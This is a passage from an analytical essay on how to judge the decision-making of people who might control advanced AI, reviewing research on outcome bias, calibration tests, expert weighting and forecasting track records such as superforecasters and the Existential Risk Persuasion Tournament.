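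In a fourth experiment, people predicted physicians' future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, imagining that patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. Of the tasks in the paper, this one is the closest to choosing a controller. The bias appeared here too, but it was usually small. The average gap between lucky and unlucky physicians was about three points, although it reached nearly twelve for one of the heart operations.

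*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the first experiment with 692 participants, again found that outcomes influenced the ratings. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons (2020) describe this tendency as pervasive, citing studies of ethical decisions among others.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is still useful evidence when the observer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, and that it may be nearly the only evidence when decision-makers have reason to deceive. Outsiders would often be in that position with a controller. They would learn that the attack had failed long before they learned what the team had believed about its chances, if they ever learned it.

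Nearly all decisions also involve both skill and luck, including those in fields where people measure skill well. In poker, luck mostly averages out over thousands of hands. It can't over one decision, so even afterwards people could learn little about a controller's judgment from a pivotal act. Carlsmith adds that some critical tries may be safe however people go about them, because the danger they fear doesn't exist. In those cases, a foolish controller could succeed as well as a wise one.

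But the purpose of an assessment is to choose the controller before the act, when there is no outcome to mislead assessors. They can also avoid outcome bias when they look at smaller decisions, by rating a leader's reasoning and sealing the rating before anyone knows the result. They would still need a way to recognize good reasoning.

### Lucky careers

Candidates for control over advanced AI usually have impressive careers, but such careers can result from luck rather than good judgment. If 1,000 people each take five even gambles, about 31 will win all five by chance alone. Anyone who then looks for leaders among the winners will be choosing from people whose perfect records don't reflect skill.

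Suppose, more realistically, that 100 of the 1,000 are good judges who win each gamble 70% of the time. About 17 of them will win all five, along with about 28 of the other 900. So a little over a third of those with perfect records are good judges, compared with a tenth of the whole pool. Someone who picked a leader from those with perfect records would probably pick one who was merely lucky, but would still be much more likely to get a good judge than by choosing at random from the whole pool.

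Early luck can also lead to later success. The Stanford professor William Barnett (2015) notes that finding venture capitalists who beat the market requires sampling only the most successful, and that the same is true of slot machines. A minority of venture capitalists do win repeatedly, but he suggests that this may be because their first successes give them preferential access to what keeps them successful. Likewise, a founder whose first company did well can hire better people for the second, so a second success is not independent evidence of good judgment.

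Spectacular success can be a sign of poor judgment. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue this about accurate predictions of extreme events. They derive the claim from a formal model of forecasting and report consistent results from two laboratory experiments and from professional forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes those forecasts as three years of quarterly predictions for interest rates and inflation. The experts who had a big success by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long run.

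The reason, as NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, is that extreme outcomes are very rare, and forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to predict them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a crash happens in one year out of 20. Careful forecasters predict a crash in 2% of years, and half of those predictions are right. Excitable forecasters predict one in 20% of years, and a tenth of those predictions are right. In an average year, 1% of the careful forecasters and 2% of the excitable ones correctly predict a crash. If the two groups are equally large, two-thirds of the forecasters celebrated for predicting a crash are excitable. Yet counting both false alarms and missed crashes, the excitable forecasters are wrong in 21% of years and the careful ones in only 5%.

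Some leaders of AI companies are famous for having expected rapid progress when most experts did not. That could reflect excellent judgment or a general readiness to believe in extraordinary things. The prediction alone can't show which, but the rest of their forecasting record might. Denrell and Fang's result is therefore a problem for the sceptic as well as for people known for bold predictions, because nobody could know that such people were poor forecasters without complete records that separate good forecasters from bad ones.

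Management researchers have tried to measure how much of a company's success comes from its chief executive. They take a profit measure such as return on assets, remove the effects of the year, the industry and the firm, and attribute the remaining differences between chief executives to the executives themselves. Most estimates of this "CEO effect" have been near 15% of the variation in profits.

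Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, argued that most of the measured effect of chief executives could be chance. Using real data, he estimated that they accounted for 17.7% of the variation in profits. He then replaced the profits with random numbers, which no chief executive could have influenced, and repeated the analysis 100 times. The estimated effect still averaged 13.3%. Samples like this have only five or six years of data for each chief executive, usually too few for random differences to average out. After allowing for chance, Fitza put the effect that researchers could clearly detect at between 3.9% and 5.0%.

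Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated his analysis and got similar results, but objected to his interpretation. A standard correction for the number of variables in the model left a CEO effect of 13.0% in the real data and none in the random data. They preferred a method designed for nested data (years within chief executives, chief executives within firms, and firms within industries). It gave about 22% for the real data and 0.1% for the random data.

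They seem right that Fitza's subtraction went too far. Random data contain only chance, whereas other things explain more than half of the variation in the real data, so chance inflates the result less there. But their random numbers were also independent from year to year, and real luck often isn't. If a competitor collapses, a firm's profits may stay high for years, and the method may credit whoever is in charge. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that the effect is still mostly due to chance under more realistic assumptions about how chance works. Quigley has also argued for a large effect with other colleagues. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, had found a much larger effect than the usual methods do, and Quigley and colleagues (2021) see growing evidence that it is meaningfully large.

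If the different influences are independent, the square root of each share is a correlation. A chief executive's contribution would then correlate with one year's profits at about 0.47 by Quigley and Graffin's estimate and about 0.2 by Fitza's. Even at the higher figure, many executives would get excellent results through luck. The contribution also includes everything that makes one chief executive's results differ from another's, including contacts and energy as well as judgment. A successful career is therefore weak evidence of judgment, but the sceptic's case holds only if it is no evidence at all.

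### Testing the familiar parts

The argument's premises concern what people can learn from whole decisions and their outcomes. The conclusion follows only if there is no other way to learn about judgment, which they do not show. The best reply to the sceptic is that a novel decision contains familiar parts, which testers can examine separately.

Nobody has decided whether to disable a rival's data centres to prevent an AI catastrophe. But people have often estimated how far along a competitor is, predicted how a government will respond to a provocation, or decided whether to trust a source. Testers can find or construct many examples of each, with answers they can check. They could also measure how readily candidates abandon a plan when new evidence counts against it.

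Part of Kahneman and Klein's work supports this case. They observe that professionals are typically skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. If skill varies by task in this way, it makes sense to test specific skills rather than ask whether someone has good judgment in general.

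They also regard the ability to recognise an anomalous situation as a mark of real expertise. Some physicians notice when a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category and deliberately search for the cause. Testers could hide an odd problem among a series of ordinary ones and see which candidates stop to ask questions. This may be the most valuable ability to test in a controller.

But fractionated expertise also counts against the reply. If an auditor's skill with invoices doesn't extend to fraud, even though both involve the same companies and often the same documents, a candidate's skill at predicting elections may not extend to predicting how a frightened government will treat an AI company. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals and their observers find it hard to tell where the expertise ends.

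The parts that nobody tests could also matter most. Suppose a decision goes well only if the controller gets six things right, each with an independent 90% chance. The decision then has a 53% chance of going well. If better selection raised the chance to 95% for the four things that can be tested, the overall chance would rise to 66%. But suppose the other two, perhaps thinking of the right options and weighing the ends, have only a 50% chance each. Then the same improvement would raise the overall chance from 16% to 20%.

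Supporters of this reply would need to show that people who do well on the parts also do well when they have to combine them under pressure, with their own interests at stake. They can't show this for pivotal acts, but they could try to show it for other decisions that were new to the people who made them, such as a commander's first battle or a company's first serious accident. Together, these cases form a reference class of unfamiliar decisions. If scores on the parts predicted who coped well across many such cases, it would be reasonable to expect them to help predict who would cope well with the next one. If they predicted success only in situations like those in the tests, the sceptic would be right about pivotal acts.

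## Calibration tests

Estimating likelihoods is probably the easiest part of judgment to test. A tester collects statements that are definitely true or false, asks the candidate how likely each one is to be true, and compares the answers with the facts. The tester doesn't have to wait for a crisis, and one candidate can give dozens of answers in an hour.

Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the statements prove true. If a well-calibrated person gives each of a hundred statements a 90% chance of being true, about ninety of them are. Someone who gives the same estimates when only sixty are true is overconfident. An underconfident person says "60%" about statements that are nearly always true.

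The usual overall mark is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the truth:

*B* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²,

where *N* is the number of statements, *f* is the probability stated for each one, and *o* is 1 if it was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. Someone who knows every answer can score 0, and someone who always says 50% scores exactly 0.25.

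Suppose someone says 90% every time, and 57% of the statements are true. Each true statement contributes (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each false one contributes 0.9², or 0.81. The average score is 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81, or about 0.354, which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time.

| Probability stated every time | Brier score if 57% of the statements are true |
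| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 57% | 0.245 |
| 80% | 0.298 |
| 90% | 0.354 |

Even answering 57% every time, the best single answer, scores barely better than answering 50% every time. To do much better, the person would have to give higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones. Psychologists call this ability discrimination. Someone who always says 57% is perfectly calibrated here but shows no discrimination.

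Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, use a standard formula that separates the two:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty depends only on the share of statements that are true, and is highest when half of them are. For the person who always says 90%, the three terms are 0.245, 0 and 0.109. Overconfidence accounts for the whole difference in score between that person and someone who always says 57%.

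A person can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, imagines two experts who each predict rain on 1,000 days, using probabilities from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points, each equally often. For the first expert, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For the second, it never rains when the stated probability is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The first expert is perfectly calibrated, but the second has the better Brier score, about 0.083 compared with 0.168 (lower is better). Most people would prefer the second expert's advice on whether to carry an umbrella, so testers who look only at calibration could pick the wrong person.

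### A test of nearly two thousand officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) tests calibration using 63,130 assessments by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. These officials are much like the people who would advise or overrule a controller.

He recruited them through four military colleges: the National War College in the United States, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School, the Canadian Forces College and the NATO Defense College. Officers who reach the rank of colonel in Canada, Europe and the United States normally have to complete a graduate degree at such a college. Between 2015 and 2023, the four colleges ran the online surveys as part of their core courses, and participants received individual feedback on their biases in return. Participation was voluntary, but more than 90% of most classes took part. About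 three-quarters of the participants were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government.

Each survey contained 30 to 40 statements about military, economic and political affairs. Most were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Participants were told not to look anything up.

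Most participants answered with percentages. These are some of the results.

| Stated probability | Share of the statements that were true |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

When officials claimed to be certain, by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of the participants scored worse than 0.25, the score they would have gotten by answering 50% to everything. The scores of 16% of participants were worse than the expected score from picking probabilities at random.

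The statements that the officials rated as more likely were true more often, so they knew something about the subjects, but their overconfidence roughly cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better by making every answer less certain.

All nineteen groups of officials were overconfident, and he found no significant difference between men and women or between soldiers and civilians. The officials were considerably more overconfident than the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, and about as overconfident as 775 people who took one of the same surveys through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* reports that he has found similar biases among students and financial professionals. A career in national security had apparently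 done little to correct these officials' overconfidence, so a candidate's seniority is a poor substitute for a test.

### Briefings, opposite questions and words

Friedman also built several comparisons into the surveys. In one, a random group of 689 participants first read about how overconfident earlier officials had been and how those officials could have scored better. The reading took about two minutes on average. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who went straight to the questions.

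That is a useful gain for two minutes' reading, but even the group that read the briefing did worse on average than someone would by always answering 50%. About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution, so the briefing did little to help people tell true statements from false ones. Each participant took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the caution lasted until the following week.

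Another comparison used pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, half of a group estimated the probability that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the probability that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to agree with any statement they are given.

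A bias of this size could change a controller's decision. In the earlier example of a team deciding whether to disable its rivals' data centres, attacking was better if the probability that the rivals were close and careless exceeded about 47%. Suppose the team would answer 55% when asked how likely it is that the rivals are close and careless, and also 55% when asked how likely it is that they are slower or more careful. The first answer favours an attack. The second implies a probability of only 45% that the rivals are close and careless, which favours waiting, so the wording of the question could determine whether the team attacks and risks a war.

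The officials were even more overconfident about the future than about the present. However, Friedman had only 2,546 forecasts and couldn't make them as difficult as the factual questions, so he doesn't claim that forecasting itself caused the difference. He also let some participants answer in words that American intelligence agencies use instead of percentages. Statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, and those they gave a "remote chance" were true 12% of the time. The percentage format therefore explains little of the overconfidence.

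### What the surveys leave out

Officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, so Friedman presents his results as a measure of intuition, which is only one part of national security decisions. He argues that intuition still matters because first impressions influence later analysis and because officials often have to decide quickly and under stress. Both points apply to a controller who has a few weeks to decide and trusts few people enough to consult them. Friedman would like institutions to correct for their members' intuitions where they can, but he notes that groups sometimes make individual errors worse.

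Psychologists have often found that people are overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. The finding that statements rated at 90% were true 57% of the time therefore depends partly on how hard the questions were. Comparing groups that took the same survey is more informative than the 57% figure alone, and testers comparing two candidates would have to give them equally hard questions.

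People can also be very poorly calibrated about work they take seriously. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that the scientists in charge of medical trials gave an average probability of 72% that a trial would close on time, but only 13% did. Their Brier score for that question was 0.52, about twice as bad as always saying 50%. On whether a trial would achieve its main result, they scored 0.25, the same as always saying 50%, even though they had a moderate ability to tell which trials would succeed. A controller's plan would also be the controller's own project, so a test about other people's affairs could miss some of the overconfidence.

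### Underconfident analysts in Canada

Real intelligence work can produce the opposite bias. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts that fifteen Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal versions of their reports, and outside experts later determined what happened.

The Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%. The analysts were mostly underconfident, especially about hard questions and about questions that mattered more to policymakers. Greater underconfidence on hard questions is the reverse of the usual pattern. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, this time in forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely".

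Mandel and Barnes excluded forecasts that were too vague to convert to a probability and those whose outcome was unclear. When they added the vague forecasts back and assigned each a probability of 50%, the Brier score rose to 0.097, still far better than the officials' scores in the American and European colleges. But the analysts chose what to forecast, so nobody can tell how they would have done on Friedman's questions.

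Mandel and Barnes suggest the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers. Managers reviewed every forecast and colleagues often commented, so the scores partly reflect the whole office's judgment. A Policy Options article on the same research also points out that it is hard to be overconfident when one is right most of the time.

Other studies of intelligence work have given mixed results. Friedman cites one in which American estimates about nuclear proliferation were quite overconfident at first but improved over time, and another in which American analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. Calibration seems to depend on the task and setting as well as the person. A candidate who did well as an analyst, with a manager checking each figure, might do much worse when in charge.

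Underconfidence is usually less dangerous than overconfidence, and it is easier to correct afterwards. Mandel and Barnes moved the Canadian forecasts further from 50%, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. This reduced the average gap from perfect calibration from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They warn other organisations not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own forecasts. A controller should be especially wary of the adjustment, because someone who treats every 90% forecast as certain has no reason to prepare for being wrong.

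### Training people to be calibrated

Calibration training usually involves having people state probabilities, showing them how they did, and testing them again. Instructional videos may help too. Friedman cites an experiment by Megan Kelly and David Mandel in which six such videos made intelligence analysts' judgments significantly more accurate.

Feedback doesn't always improve calibration. In *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, 69 junior doctors diagnosed twelve cases and rated their confidence. Those who received feedback were no better calibrated overall than those who didn't. They were just as overconfident about the cases they got wrong, and more underconfident about the cases they got right.

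*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* raises a related worry that warning analysts against overconfidence, without first checking how confident they are, may make everyone more cautious, including those who were already too cautious, and leave decision-makers with vaguer advice. A general warning was reasonable for Friedman's officials, nearly all of whom were overconfident, but would probably have done harm if given to the Canadian analysts.

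### Weighting experts by their scores

Calibration test scores can determine how much weight to give each expert on a panel, as well as who passes or fails. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for this weighting called the classical model. Analysts have applied it to volcanoes, invasive species, public health and many other subjects.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain how it works. The experts answer target questions, whose answers the client needs but nobody knows, and calibration questions, whose answers the analysts know or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The analysts then calculate two scores from the calibration questions:

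- Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have done at least as badly by bad luck. If an expert gives ten ranges, three misses or more would happen by chance 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. (The full calculation also takes account of the middle estimates.)
- Information is higher when the ranges are narrower. For a share of the population, a range from 5% to 10% is more useful than one from 3% to 90%.

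The analysts multiply each expert's accuracy and information scores to get the expert's weight, and experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. Accuracy scores often differ between experts by a factor of thousands, but information scores usually differ by a factor of only about three, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy by being precise. Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate.

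A handful of questions isn't enough to reliably tell well-calibrated experts from overconfident ones. Cooke compares a perfectly calibrated expert with a badly overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. The overconfident expert has a 24% chance of getting the higher accuracy score with five questions, and a 14% chance with ten.

The important question in choosing a controller is whether people who do well on the calibration questions also do well on the target questions. Nobody can check this in most studies, such as one in which a panel estimated the chances that two species of Asian carp would become established in Lake Erie. Cooke mentions that analysts later observed the target quantities in a few studies, but the answers usually don't arrive in time to help with the decision.

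Researchers have therefore mostly checked the method by setting aside some of the calibration questions, calculating the weights from the rest, and seeing how well the weighted panel answers the ones set aside. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for the 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. On the combined score, the weighted panel beat a simple average of the experts in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be about 0.001.

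The advantage was smaller than it first looked. When the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to check them, the weighted panel's combined score was typically 3.4 times that of the simple average. On new questions it was about 1.4 times as high. The weighted panel was somewhat less statistically accurate than the simple average on the new questions, but it scored higher overall because its ranges were about twice as informative. In *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, the weighted panel also did somewhat worse on new questions than on those used to set its weights, but it still beat the simple average.

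Earlier checks gave mixed results. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem, found that weighting did better in nine of fourteen studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. All three researchers removed one question at a time, and Cooke objects that this biases the result against weighting, because removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly, and the researchers then test the panel on that question. A team led by Justin Eggstaff, which tried every way of dividing the questions, found that weighting did better in 45 of 62 studies.

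Cooke's objection is sound and Eggstaff's results support it, though Cooke has an obvious interest in defending his own method. Skill at one set of questions seems to carry over to similar questions from the same field, but nobody has shown that it extends to questions of a different kind. A controller would face many of those.

The analysts would also struggle to write good calibration questions for a pivotal act. Colson and Cooke say that these should come from the experts' own field, not from general knowledge such as the population of Venice, but pivotal acts have no experts. Colson and Cooke also note that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour, and they rule out subjects with no relevant science or measurements, such as the behaviour of a god. Predicting what frightened governments and a superhuman AI will do is close to both cases.

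### Using calibration to assess controllers

A calibration test is still worth giving, partly because it takes so little time. Friedman needed about twenty minutes per class to run a survey, process the answers and give everyone feedback. The classical model takes more work, but the effort would be trivial compared with what depends on a controller.

The test can also expose overconfidence that could lead someone to act without investigating first. In the earlier example, a team is deciding whether to disable its rivals' data centres. If the leader thinks there is a 90% chance that the rivals are close and careless, finding out for certain seems to be worth only 7 points. If the right figure is 57%, it is worth about 30. Colleagues might not notice the mistake, because the leader would prefer acting to waiting in either case.

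Candidates can prepare for the test, though. They can learn from a report like this one that it is usually wise to say 60% instead of 90%. In the example at the start of this section, changing every answer from 90% to 80% would improve the Brier score from 0.354 to 0.298 without the candidate learning anything about the subject. If the new caution lasts, coaching has made the candidate a better controller, but the score is misleading if the caution ends with the test.

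Hedging is even easier. A candidate who answered 50% to everything would have outscored 68% of Friedman's officials and, if half the statements were true, would also have been perfectly calibrated. To prevent this, testers can make about half the statements true and require a Brier score well below 0.25, which nobody can reach without telling true statements from false ones. They should not grade on calibration alone, because a candidate who knew all the answers could cheat by giving 90% to nine true statements and one false one. The information score in the classical model also helps against hedging, but only a little, because accuracy counts for much more.

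It would make sense to train all the candidates and retest them months later, without warning, on new questions that include some about their own projects. Those who were still badly overconfident would be poor choices, especially if they had seen their earlier results. The retest would mainly help to rule people out. None of these studies measured whether people with better scores later made better decisions, so it is unknown how well the test would predict someone's judgment about a pivotal act.

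The test also covers only one part of judgment. Because the tester supplies the statements, a good score doesn't show whether a candidate would think of the right options or choose good goals.

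## Forecasting track records

A forecasting track record is a person's past forecasts scored against what happened. It is a closer test of what a controller would have to do than a calibration quiz, because most quiz questions are about facts somebody already knows, while estimating in January whether a government will still be in office in December takes judgment as well as memory. Building a track record takes years, but thousands of people have done it, and researchers have studied some of them closely.

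### Tetlock's experts

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events, most of them no more than five years away. Inside their own fields, these experts struggled to beat experts from other fields, and on changes of leader, policy shifts and economic indicators they had trouble beating a rule that simply projected past rates of change. Many readers took Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) as proof of the broader claim that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

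Tetlock divided the experts into foxes and hedgehogs, terms he borrowed from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Foxes, who drew on several theories and half-doubted all of them, forecast better than hedgehogs, who explained everything with one. The experts the media consulted most were also more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Both findings are a little worrying for anyone choosing a controller from among the heads of AI companies, who are famous and have often been committed to one big idea for a decade or more.

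### Superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, paid university teams to compete at forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. It gathered over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012, and measured their accuracy with the Brier score. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as a way to compare people, teams and algorithms on equal terms and find out which make more accurate estimates on which topics.

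At the end of each year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in teams together. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, explain how this separated skill from luck. If the top scores were mostly luck, the superforecasters would drift back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that, two years in a row and across hundreds of questions, they did not.

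AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives two figures from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. Roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between all forecasters' performance in consecutive years was 0.65. If both years measure the same lasting quality equally well, that correlation implies that about 65% of the variation in a year's scores comes from lasting differences between people, and the other 35% from luck and passing circumstances. This consistency is very good for a test of judgment, and it makes forecasting scores much better evidence of skill than a successful career.

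The two figures don't fit together perfectly. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would leave only about 27% of the top 2% still there a year later, not 70%. The correlation may have been higher among the best forecasters, or the project may have defined "status" more generously. But working in elite teams probably helped too. When the project randomly assigned other volunteers to work in teams or alone, the teams did significantly better in all four years. So the 70% partly reflects the benefit of working with other superforecasters, and a controller with an excellent record from such a team might do worse without it.

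Other evidence suggests that forecasting skill is fairly general. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. People who did well on one region, question format or time span tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor accounted for much of the pattern. Kahneman and Klein's example of auditors, who were good with invoices but poor at spotting fraud, had suggested that skill might be much patchier. However, all the questions were about world affairs, so the finding doesn't show that the skill extends to, say, predicting what an AI will do.

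The better forecasters were more intelligent, knew more about politics and were more willing to look for evidence against their own views. The best single behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often they updated their forecasts. A tester could measure such traits when a candidate has no record, but once enough forecasts can be scored, past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than traits do.

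Claims about how much superforecasters outperform everyone else need more care. AI Impacts reports that the Good Judgment Project beat a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information by 25 to 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally credited the superforecasters with such victories, but a correction credits the project's best method of combining forecasts. An institution could use that method, but its success is weaker evidence about whether to trust any one person.

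### Distant and unprecedented events

Most tournament questions had answers within about a year. Superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. But in *Superforecasting*, Tetlock wrote that nobody had shown they could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". A controller deciding whether to ban rival AI projects would need some idea of what the world would be like a decade or more later.

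Tetlock and colleagues later checked a few forecasts of that kind. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked small groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered questions about changes to national borders. By 2022 all the outcomes were known.

| Subject | Specialists' average Brier score | Other forecasters' average Brier score |
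| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The proliferation specialists were clearly better than the others, and they also beat a rule that was given in advance the rate at which countries would go nuclear. When they put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The border specialists had no advantage. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the same team says the study undercuts the common view that specialists in world politics can hardly beat well-informed generalists, but the results undercut it only for proliferation.

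The proliferation result is encouraging but fragile. It comes from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only 15 in total counted as specialists. They spent about a minute on each country, and only three countries on the list (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues say that any long-range predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

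Tetlock and colleagues also examined how a less peaceful period would have changed the rankings. In 1997, the proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had, the specialists would have had a worse Brier score than the others, 0.85 against 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues conclude that unexpected catastrophes will displace the top forecasters whenever experts had dismissed the risk more than the public had.

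A long quiet period can therefore make complacency look like skill. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance of happening each year, another gives it 10%, and we initially consider them equally likely to be right. The first will get the better score in every quiet year. But after ten quiet years, the probability that the first is right has risen only to about 72%, because even at 10% a year there is a 35% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. That is too little evidence for choosing between two would-be controllers, even though their scores would look very different.

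### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought 169 people together to forecast threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of participants: superforecasters with a record of accuracy over short periods, and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both groups for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

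The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. If track records could settle such a dispute, people would know whether to prefer a controller who fears AI or one who thinks the fear is exaggerated.

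The institute therefore checked whether people who were accurate about the near future leaned towards one side. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate overall. Both groups far outperformed a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a computer program that predicted no change or one that predicted the current trend would continue.

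The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem. The participants were all good forecasters, and with only 38 questions, much of the difference between their scores was probably luck, which wouldn't correlate with anything. The check also compared accuracy with participants' opinions about 2100, and nobody yet knows which of those opinions are right. The result does show that we can't use this tournament's scores to decide whom to believe about long-run risk.

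Both groups made the same mistake about AI. These are the average probabilities they gave beforehand to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
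| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to get much cheaper than it did, and expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The superforecasters' usual caution about dramatic change seems to have served them badly on AI, the subject that matters most for a controller, because change there was unusually fast.

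Four years later, the bias apparently persists. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey from that April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. If it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The controllers will probably have been chosen before anyone can tell whether those dates were too early or too late.

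### Scoring the Federal Reserve

People sometimes use track records to judge officials who already have power. When Janet Yellen was a candidate to lead the Federal Reserve, *Wall Street Journal* reporters Hilsenrath and Peterson (2013) scored the forecasts of its policymakers. They found more than 700 predictions about growth, jobs and inflation that 14 officials had made in speeches and testimony from 2009 to 2012. They marked each prediction from −1 (far off) to 1 (nearly perfect) and averaged the marks.

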